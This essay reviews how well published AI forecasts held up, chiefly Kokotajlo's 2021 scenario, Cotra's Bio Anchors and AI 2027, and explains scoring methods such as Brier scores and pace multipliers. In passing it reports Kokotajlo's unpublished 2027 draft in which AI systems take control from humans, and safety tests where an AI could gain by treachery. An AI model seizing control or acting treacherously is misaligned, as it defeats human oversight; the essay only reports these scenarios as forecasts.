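# How accurate early AI forecasts were, and which errors recur

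## What was forecast and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect business, politics and daily life. People have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, but most early ones had no date or number, so nobody could mark them right or wrong. In the past decade, researchers, forecasting organizations and a few individual writers have published forecasts with dates and numbers. Many of those dates have now passed, and several people have checked the forecasts. These checks matter because some of the same forecasters are now using much the same methods to predict the 2030s.

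### The kinds of forecast

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared their forecasts with what had happened by then.

A forecaster who builds a numerical model never picks the date directly. The forecaster picks the inputs, and the date falls out of the arithmetic. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model called Biological Anchors, which estimates when AGI will arrive (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the day, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many AGI would take, as a weighted average of several guesses tied to biology, such as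 the computing capacity of the human brain. The other main input was the yearly growth of "effective compute", meaning the operations a developer can afford multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. With steady growth the calculation comes down to:

years to AGI = log(operations needed ÷ operations available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s, but its inputs can already be checked. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her figures implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from one input, the efficiency of training methods, which rose by 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. If twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute separate GPT-3 from AGI, the formula gives about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the observed one.

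A scenario forecast is a year-by-year story of the future in which each year is the likely continuation of the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is the best-known one whose dates have arrived. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

Probability questions are narrower. They name an event and a date, and the forecaster answers with a percentage. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast catastrophic risks, including AI. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some questions ask for a range instead of a percentage. For each of 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini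 (2025) asked readers for a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Their ranges for how AI would rank in a programming contest were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them, so Carlini could identify the readers' overconfidence before any answers were known.

### What a forecast can be about

AI forecasts can be grouped by whether they concern what AI can do, how widely people use it, how it affects politics and society, or how fast companies build the factories and data centers behind it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the year 2025, with questions that touch on the first three subjects. Respondents predicted scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled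 up to a full year), and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Other forecasts addressed the fourth subject. Kokotajlo, for example, predicted that many new chip factories would be running by 2024.

A forecast can be right about some of these subjects and wrong about others. A forecaster might expect language models to write persuasive political messages and campaigns to pay for them, and conclude that "AI will swing elections." If both expectations come true but voters don't change their minds, the forecaster was right about capability and use but wrong about politics.

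The evidence also differs in quality. A benchmark produces a score on a known day, but measuring AI's effect on an election requires estimating how people would have voted without it. Epoch AI suspects that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Resolution and the Brier score

Resolution is the decision, after the date has passed, on whether or how far a forecast came true. Even with carefully written questions this can go wrong. The 2025 survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of the danger its models posed in four areas. One area was persuasion, the closest of the four to politics, and OpenAI dropped that category during the year, so the question has no answer. Results also move after publication. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% as the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks,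 and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error. (A median forecast is the middle value, with half the forecasters on each side.)

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

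OpenAI did raise its rating in the three remaining areas. The median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. The squared errors are 0.40² = 0.16, 0.70² = 0.49 and 0.35² = 0.1225, which average to about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. Epoch AI instead counted how many medians fell on the correct side of 50%, and two of the three did. Three questions about one company's decisions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy with much confidence, but how well they appear to have done here depends on the measure.

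Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen it. But squaring also discards the sign of the error. A forecast of 70% for something that never happens scores 0.49, and so does a forecast of 30% for something that does, although the first was too high and the second too low. To find out which errors recur, we therefore have to record the sign as well as the score.

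### Median dates, likely paths and long stories

The median date for an event is the date by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of happening. The most likely year usually comes earlier, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is set in or near the year they then thought most likely, while Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers that compared the old most likely year with newer medians, which made the change in the forecasts look larger than it was.

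A forecast of a whole path can be unlikely even if each step in it is the most likely one, as Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a startling event in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is that nothing startling happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will describe three years without a startling event. Yet the chance of at least one such event in 36 months is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

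Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to be entirely right. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the author should expect about two to be wrong. (The 11% figure also holds without independence if 80% is the chance of each detail given that the earlier ones came true, which is closer to how a year-by-year scenario is written.) Lifland accepts this trade-off because specific statements, though less likely to be true than vague ones, give readers something to argue with. A few wrong details are therefore weak evidence against a scenario, but they are stronger evidence if they err in the same direction.

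### Naming the direction of an error

A forecast is an overestimate if it predicted more of something than happened, or predicted it sooner than it happened, and an underestimate if it predicted less or later. People easily misapply this rule to forecasts about construction.

In a hypothetical example, construction begins in January 2021 on a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. A forecaster expects the fab to open in January 2024 and its monthly output to then rise by 20,000 wafers each year during its ramp, the period in which a new fab works up to its planned output. The fab opens in January 2025 and ramps exactly as forecast.

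| Date | Forecast output (wafers a month) | Actual output (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 20,000 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| End of 2026 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Two graders can score the same outcome differently and both be right. At the end of 2025, one can report that a fab is a year late and the other that it makes half the forecast output. Twelve months later the fab is still a year late, but its output has risen to two-thirds of the forecast, so only the second grader's error has shrunk. A grader might also use a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the forecast speed. Construction took four years instead of the forecast three, so the pace multiplier is 0.75.

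All of these figures describe an overestimate of how fast the fab would be built, which is also an underestimate of how long it would take. Discussions of chip factories often confuse the two, because "they underestimated construction" could mean that factories went up faster than expected or slower. It is safer to state the error in terms of what had been built or shipped by a given date.

### Weaknesses of scoring after the fact

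The terms of a probability question are fixed in advance, but anyone scoring a scenario has to decide afterwards which sentences were predictions. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), the grader went through three years of Kokotajlo's text, listed what looked like meaningful predictions, and marked them all in about an hour, mostly by intuition. A language model given the same task found two predictions that the grader had missed.

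The score also depends on how individual results are counted and averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that actual progress was 58–66% of the forecast pace when averaged by category. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, scored 48% on 69 predictions when only full hits counted and 57% when partial hits received half credit.

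Vague predictions tend to be graded leniently. One of the graded items in Kokotajlo's scenario was the claim that in 2022 "the hype is building", which would be hard to refute in any year. AI 2027 described coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. The AI Futures Project did not find especially heavy use of agents in this way, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct because people were letting agents work with more autonomy.

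Psychologists have studied hindsight bias at length, including in financial forecasting and elections, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified over 800 articles on it. In an experiment in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, memories also shifted toward the outcome, but participants rated that outcome as *less* foreseeable once they knew it.

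Although a written forecast can't change in memory as these did, a grader's sense of how hard it was to make may change over time. The 2025 evaluation of Kokotajlo's scenario rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), so the grader had to reconstruct what had seemed likely in 2021.

Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters can influence one another. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, raises the suspicion that everyone's views on when advanced AI will arrive come from the same ten or so people. Some of the dated record supports this. Kokotajlo took the computing costs in the 2021 scenario largely from Cotra. In early 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola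 Jurkovic were developing. Lifland had moved from 2038 to 2035 the year before, and attributes this at least partly to time spent around people who expected AGI sooner. If three such forecasts miss in the same direction, they may share one mistake rather than contain three independent ones.

### Two generalizations to test

Two generalizations about the direction of these errors are plausible enough to need testing. Forecasters may overestimate AI's political effects, and they may underestimate how much industry will have finished building by a given date. The 2025 survey weakly supports both, since Epoch AI found that respondents overestimated public concern about AI and underestimated the revenue of AI companies. But revenue measures use, and it can rise without any factory being finished sooner.

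"Political effect" is also a loose term. It covers AI propaganda (political content written, targeted or spread with AI to change opinions), the salience of AI (how much the public cares about it as an issue), and what governments do. "Building" covers fabs, data centers, the supply of chips and the money companies commit to all three. A forecaster might overestimate propaganda and underestimate legislation, or overestimate the number of fabs and underestimate spending. Either generalization would then be wrong as a general rule, even if part of it were still true.

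## The 2021 scenario "What 2026 looks like", checked against events

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it for a workshop on short histories of the future. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed and wasn't built for conversation.

He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and work backward, whereas real events don't follow a chosen ending. Writing forward a year at a time made him ask at every step what would happen next, and he often had no good answer. In several places he found his own text implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. Without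 one for comparison, reviewers can say how often he was right but not whether other informed people would have done as well.

The published text stops at 2026, so graders have scored only the years before Kokotajlo's boldest claims. At the time, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029, and in his unfinished draft of 2027, AI systems take control from humans. He found that part difficult to write and published the rest without it.

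### 2022 and 2023: chatbots and the cost of training

In the story, GPT-3 becomes obsolete in 2022. The big AI companies all have models of about its size that also learn from images, and they adapt these models to answer questions and chat. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, although intellectuals find them shallow and they have few serious uses. In reality, ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had imagined the models of December 2022 as somewhat better than those the public could use by then.

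In his scenario for 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and training one takes a year, hundreds of millions of dollars and a significant share of Nvidia's chip output. Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year. Investors put large sums into new apps, most of which don't work yet.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo for *Asterisk* and judged that he was right about training costs and revenue. Training runs did cost more than $100 million, and OpenAI ended 2023 with annualized revenue of over $2 billion. Revenue above the cost of one training run is a low bar, since a company also has to pay its staff, run the model for its customers and train the next one. But Collier points out that few people were forecasting even this much in 2021.

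### 2024 and 2025: "bureaucracies" and Diplomacy

Much of the scenario's technical story concerns what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, programs that call a language model many times, giving each call its own instructions and passing text from one call to the next. If a user types "Buy me a USB stick," one part of the program reads the command and passes it to a "smart buyer" part, which searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase.

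In the story's 2022, bureaucracies are mostly an aspiration. By 2024, some of them have the model write notes to itself as it works through a problem, but its notes wander off topic and turn into gibberish. In 2025, developers lose interest in making models bigger. Instead, they let models run longer before answering and look for ways to train whole bureaucracies.

Researchers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the larger structures "agent frameworks". Kokotajlo correctly predicted that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then chatbots that reason in writing, then agents that carry out tasks. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He dated one step slightly too late, underestimating capability. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024,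 when the models in his story still couldn't do this reliably.

Kokotajlo also expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Meta's program Cicero reached a high standard in 2022, so he again underestimated AI's capability, by about three years. But Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero did as well as humans only when its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembered it, Cicero's developers thought that players who knew could trick it into giving up its resources.

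The game mattered because it led to the assistants of 2026. In the story, developers put a language model inside a game-playing system, trained the whole system by trial and error, and then used the same method for practical work. Real agents came at about the time he expected, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

Kokotajlo's largest technical underestimate may be how fast training methods would improve, though reviewers rarely mention it. In the story, better methods cut the computation needed to train a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Cheaper hardware also cuts the price of that computation tenfold, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars costs ten million. The tenfold gain from methods works out to about 58% a year. Kokotajlo thought his forecast was about 50% faster than Cotra's, but according to the review of Cotra's model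 in Astral Codex Ten, training methods actually improved by about 200% a year. At that rate, efficiency triples each year and grows 243-fold in five years.

### 2026: assistants that finally work

The scenario's last chapter opens with "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." In it, assistants do serious economic work, start-ups multiply and the stock market goes wild. Both Collier and Kokotajlo count this forecast as a clear success.

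The scenario got some details wrong. It overestimated one use of AI, describing an assistant that is also a companion, plays video games with its user and learns new ones every month. Kokotajlo now says he should have roughly calculated the business case, because processing a game's images is very expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

He did better on safety research. He expected researchers in 2025 to build test situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and people to argue over the confusing results. Collier says this happened a lot that year. He also expected an AI to have written most of at least one popular post on the forum LessWrong by then, but neither he nor Collier could remember one.

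The chapter ends by discussing how chatbots talk about themselves. Kokotajlo expected companies to start with chatbots that deny having feelings. He expected users to find these boring, and competition to lead companies to make chatbots that describe their pains and wishes. In 2026 he called this partly right. Companies did start with denials, and some have moved away from them, but he thinks he gave market forces too much weight.

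### Chip supply

In the story, the chip shortage begins to ease in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs." The real industry had not built that many by then. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* used Wikipedia to count seven fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier goes further, saying that nearly all the new fabs were late. She doubts that any were producing in 2024, and says the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

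The two accounts differ on how many fabs opened, but by either count the forecast overestimated how fast industry would build them, and Kokotajlo agrees. A fab takes years to build and ramp up. He also accepts that he overestimated how much AI would help design chips by then.

The same chapter describes a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs. The US government restricted chip exports in late 2022, earlier than he forecast.

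Reviewers often leave out Kokotajlo's forecast about chips in 2026: "We're in a new chip shortage." In his scenario, money is pouring in and companies are building a huge number of fabs, but the fabs take time. This forecast has largely come true. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders already account for about half of the available memory-chip capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% as a result. Kokotajlo was right about the shortage and its cause, but less accurate about how it would come about. In his scenario the industry first catches up with demand, while by Collier's account the supply of AI chips never caught up.

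### Propaganda and a divided internet

The political forecasts begin in the 2024 chapter, in which Russia and other states use language models to produce much more online propaganda. Political campaigns test many versions of a text and keep the most persuasive. Social networks nudge people away from hate speech, and developers reward chatbots in training for persuading users to adopt "better views." China does all of this more enthusiastically. In Kokotajlo's scenario, it is still too early in 2024 to know how this affects society.

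In the scenario, the internet has split by 2026 into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. Mormons have founded a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment system. Various countries have patchy, badly enforced rules against AI propaganda. Western governments can barely function, and people call it a miracle that the United States isn't in a civil war.

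Katja Grace early on questioned Kokotajlo's premise that most Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. She pointed out that many people over 40 still relied on television, radio and print. He added a note accepting that he had probably exaggerated.

His view of the whole forecast changed more slowly. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he was a bit less worried about AI propaganda, though he wasn't sure why, and that it was too early to judge. In the comments on the February 2025 evaluation, he half-joked that his prediction of a divided internet might be on track, since Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had founded Truth Social. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Some of it had happened, but less than he had feared, and the internet hadn't split as he described. He thinks this is partly because technology companies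 stopped openly taking the left's side.

He isn't certain of this verdict. He says the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he forecast or close to nothing, and he can't tell which because the people who could measure it run the bot farms and don't publish. His forecast of a divided internet, however, was clearly an overestimate, since American conservatives and liberals don't use separate email and payment systems. The amount of propaganda and its power to change minds are much harder to observe, so the evidence that he overestimated them is mainly his own impression.

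### The February 2025 evaluation

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers the chapters on 2022 to 2024. Its grader borrowed a method that the research group Arb had used on the predictions of well-known futurists. Each prediction gets a correctness score of 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also gets a difficulty score from 1 to 5, and the product of the two is its "smartness." These are the results, with an average for each year worked out from its row:

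| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the rows | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |
| Totals as published | 19 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 1.43 |

The yearly rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, for a total of 35, but the grader's published totals are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33. The grader mentions elsewhere recording 33 predictions and missing two that a language model found, so perhaps those two were added to the rows but not the totals. The published average of 1.43 doesn't match the rows either. It may come from another version of the scores, since the grader changed several of them after showing a draft to Lifland. By either count, a little over half of the predictions were fully right.

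The share of predictions that were fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader expected a decline, particularly because Kokotajlo was trying to get the general direction right, not to make concrete predictions. But with so few predictions, chance could explain much of the decline. If we shuffled the 25 verdicts randomly between the two years, 2022 would get at least seven of the fourteen "right" verdicts about 11% of the time.

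Also, the 2022 chapter is about models and products, while much of the 2024 chapter is about propaganda and censorship. The yearly totals can't show whether the score fell because 2024 was further away or because politics is harder to forecast than technology.

The grader leaned towards the second. On a quick look through the results, the specific technical claims seemed more accurate than the claims about society, and the forecasts seemed to underestimate what AI would be able to do. These impressions come from an hour's work, and the grader didn't score the two groups of claims separately.

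The difficulty ratings also make the result less impressive. The average smartness score was 3.37 out of a possible 10. Dividing this by the average correctness of 1.43 gives about 2.4, the typical difficulty of the predictions that earned points. On the grader's scale, 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means "speculative but on trend." Every prediction marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo did well mostly by seeing which trends would continue, though the grader singled out a few claims as especially impressive, including the prediction that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

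Even that verdict needed correcting. The grader had first compared the claim with a model called V3, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the forecast. The grader switched to Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, after a commenter suggested it as a better match. Because the score was for the largest run, the choice of comparison decided whether the forecast looked close or far off.

### Where reviewers disagree

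In the 2024 chapter, excitement about AI begins to fade. Expectations from the previous two years haven't come true, most people who want chatbots already use them, and growth slows. The grader called this one of the two predictions that seemed furthest off, but a commenter thought it "completely on the money."

They can both have a point because the passage makes several claims. Hype has no agreed measure, so someone who remembers 2024 as a year of disappointment can't easily be proved wrong. User numbers are easier to check. *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, October 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. Its audience had grown eightfold by October 2025, so it was far from "mostly captured" in 2023, and this part of the forecast underestimated use.

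Reviewers also disagree about the size of models. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger" than the year before. The grader called this one of his most impressive predictions, while Collier lists it among the predictions that failed, because companies did train some bigger models even as they paid more attention to efficiency. The essay itself is inconsistent, since its largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and don't grow much in 2024, yet by 2025 they "are trillions of parameters big already."

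Later accounts count the 2021 essay's prediction of chip export controls as both a success and a failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* includes the controls in a short list of things the essay got right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists them among the essay's errors, because the essay predicted them for 2024 and they came in 2022. Both descriptions are accurate, since the essay was right that the controls would happen but wrong about the date.

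Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post still gives the most generous summary, "He got it all right," though he withdraws this in the next line and names export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. He was by then helping to write AI 2027, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical forecasts held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. This fits the grader's impression but isn't fully independent support, because Nardo points readers to the grader's evaluation and to the *Asterisk* interview.

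### Did Kokotajlo underestimate the spread of AI?

Collier raised a common criticism with Kokotajlo, that people who expect fast progress in AI may be right about software but underestimate how long it takes to do things in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thinks it's a myth, and that if anything he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He gave two examples from the 2026 chapter. He had written that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, and "it's already billions." He had also written that AI wouldn't yet have sped up economic growth.

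The first example mostly stands. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across OpenAI's products. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026) reports more than a billion monthly users for Google's chatbot. We can't simply add these numbers, because many people use both and one count is weekly while the other is monthly. Depending on the overlap, the total would be between about 1.2 billion and about 2.2 billion. Other chatbots would add more.

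His claim of "billions" of users was probably premature when he made it. In October 2025, ChatGPT had a little over 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users, or about 1.5 billion in total if nobody used both. But his forecast of "hundreds of millions" for 2026 was too low on any of these counts, so he did underestimate use.

The second example is weaker. Kokotajlo actually wrote that the new AI products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet," just as the internet hadn't. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the larger figure amounts to about 0.15% of world GDP, not counting what other countries earn from selling chips and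 equipment to the US. A gain of this size, spread over several years, would be hard to see in world growth.

Kokotajlo's forecast was about what AI products would do for the economy, and Furman finds the evidence of higher productivity "debatable and not large." Spending on data centers is a different source of growth, and it would raise GDP for a while even if the finished buildings turned out to be useless. On the evidence so far, Kokotajlo's growth forecast was roughly right, and it doesn't support his claim that he underestimated AI's spread.

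Collier objected that neither example answered the question, which was about physical things, because Kokotajlo was talking about how many people use AI. Kokotajlo replied that fabs are only one kind of physical thing, and that he had also written that self-driving cars weren't coming soon. The essay contains too few forecasts about construction to settle the argument. Kokotajlo was wrong about how many fabs would be open by 2024, but in discussing the economics of 2026 he attributed the new shortage to the time it takes to build them.

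## Two later scenarios: AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the 2021 scenario, and while he worked there he could say little in public about the future. According to Astral Codex Ten, he left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised. The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a 165-page essay arguing that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Both works contain many more numbers than the 2021 scenario, so reviewers can measure the pace of events against the forecasts.

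### The story in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote AI 2027 with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from over 100 people.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI companies sell agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but often make mistakes. By late 2025, OpenBrain has Agent-1, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. It is especially good at helping with AI research. During 2026 the company automates more and more of its programming, and in 2027 it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in about a year.

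### How the pace multiplier works

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated a pace multiplier. One way to do this is to divide the time a development took in the scenario by the time it took in reality.

Company valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six to seven months. The predicted time divided by the actual time is between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact dates. The team's own score was 44%, according to Lifland's comments on the blog Second Thoughts.

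Benchmarks are harder, because a score may not reach the forecast level at all. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real faults in open-source software. The authors took 72% as the starting score and forecast 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The forecast gain was 13 points and the real gain was 2.5, so:

2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

Comparing times gives the same result if we draw the forecast as a straight line. If the 85% was due at the end of August, five months after publication, the line reaches 74.5% after about one month. Actual progress took five months, which again gives a ratio of 0.19.

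The result depends heavily on the date of the check. Epoch AI recorded a best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025. By then, the best score had risen by 68% of the forecast gain in nine months, instead of the full gain in five, for a multiplier of 0.38. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, used a score of 82% from late September and concluded that progress was roughly a month behind. Taking six months instead of five would mean a multiplier of 0.83. But that treats 82% as close enough to 85%, and the 82% comes from letting the model try each problem several times and submit its most promising answer. The forecast was an overestimate on all of these readings, but they range from progress at a fifth of the forecast speed to progress about a month late.

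### From fifteen predictions to one number

The team's overall figure of about 65% is an average across categories, so the seven predictions about computing power count once instead of seven times. Those seven were mostly on pace. If they averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to give the 75% mean for individual predictions. The team prefers the 65% figure because it is most uncertain about what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce.

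| Subject | Forecast | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slight underestimate |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | overestimate |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025 | overestimate |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace | small, except perhaps for the largest training run |
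| Speed-up of AI research by AI | well above its early-2025 level | about the level assumed for early 2025 | overestimate |

Lifland explained that the revenue and valuation scores together averaged 80%. Since valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. The average therefore makes progress look slightly slow, although the revenue forecast was too low and the valuation forecast was much too high.

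The exception on computing power matters to the scenario, in which Agent-1 comes from a single giant training run. The team's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but the team was very unsure because companies reveal so little. Companies were adding chips about as fast as forecast, but apparently weren't using them for a single run like Agent-1's.

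To assess coding ability, the team also used the 80% time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team shared at the time mistakenly showed a steeper path, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that one. Progress was therefore either slightly faster than forecast or about a third slower, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

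The research speed-up, which is how much faster a company's software research goes with AI than without it, had the lowest score, 17%. It matters most to the plot because AI improves itself in the scenario's 2027. Kokotajlo argued in the same comments that the score was harsh. When the team wrote AI 2027, METR hadn't yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The team later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, so the whole curve moved down even though its slope was about as expected.

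A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI speeds up research by 10% today and will speed it up by 20% in ten months. The actual speed-up starts at 2% and rises to 12% over the same period. The forecaster predicted the ten-point increase correctly but overestimated the starting level. The forecast path therefore reaches 12% after two months, while the actual speed-up takes ten, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.2.

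AI Futures Project also acknowledged in its replies to readers that nobody had good data on this speed-up. Only one study had timed programmers at work, and most other estimates came from asking people how much AI helped them. The lowest score, 17%, is therefore also the least certain.

The team judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, agents for everyday tasks struggled to find users, while coding agents quickly became popular. Some of these predictions were easy to make, and the team admits that its account of how companies train a model's personality was already true at publication. The scenario overstated the leading company's advantage. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, but the team estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader pointed out that companies also release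 their best models much sooner after building them than in the story, and Kokotajlo agreed.

### The August 2026 regrading

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on what is included and how it is averaged.

Part of the change is in the method, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* drops the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also grades the research speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up inside companies. The biggest remaining error is about public concern, which the authors had expected to rise much more in polls. Kokotajlo thought they perhaps should have dropped this too, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Dropping it would have made the pace higher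 still.

By then, the scenario's small underestimate of revenue in 2025 had become a large one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026 with about $65 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic had also passed the scenario's end-of-year figure of $55 billion at least three months early. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which makes its revenue look larger than OpenAI's, but OpenAI had also passed $38 billion. Valuation had caught up too by spring 2026, when Lifland considered it about on trend, though this relied on private share trading that put the leading companies a little above $1 trillion. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion.

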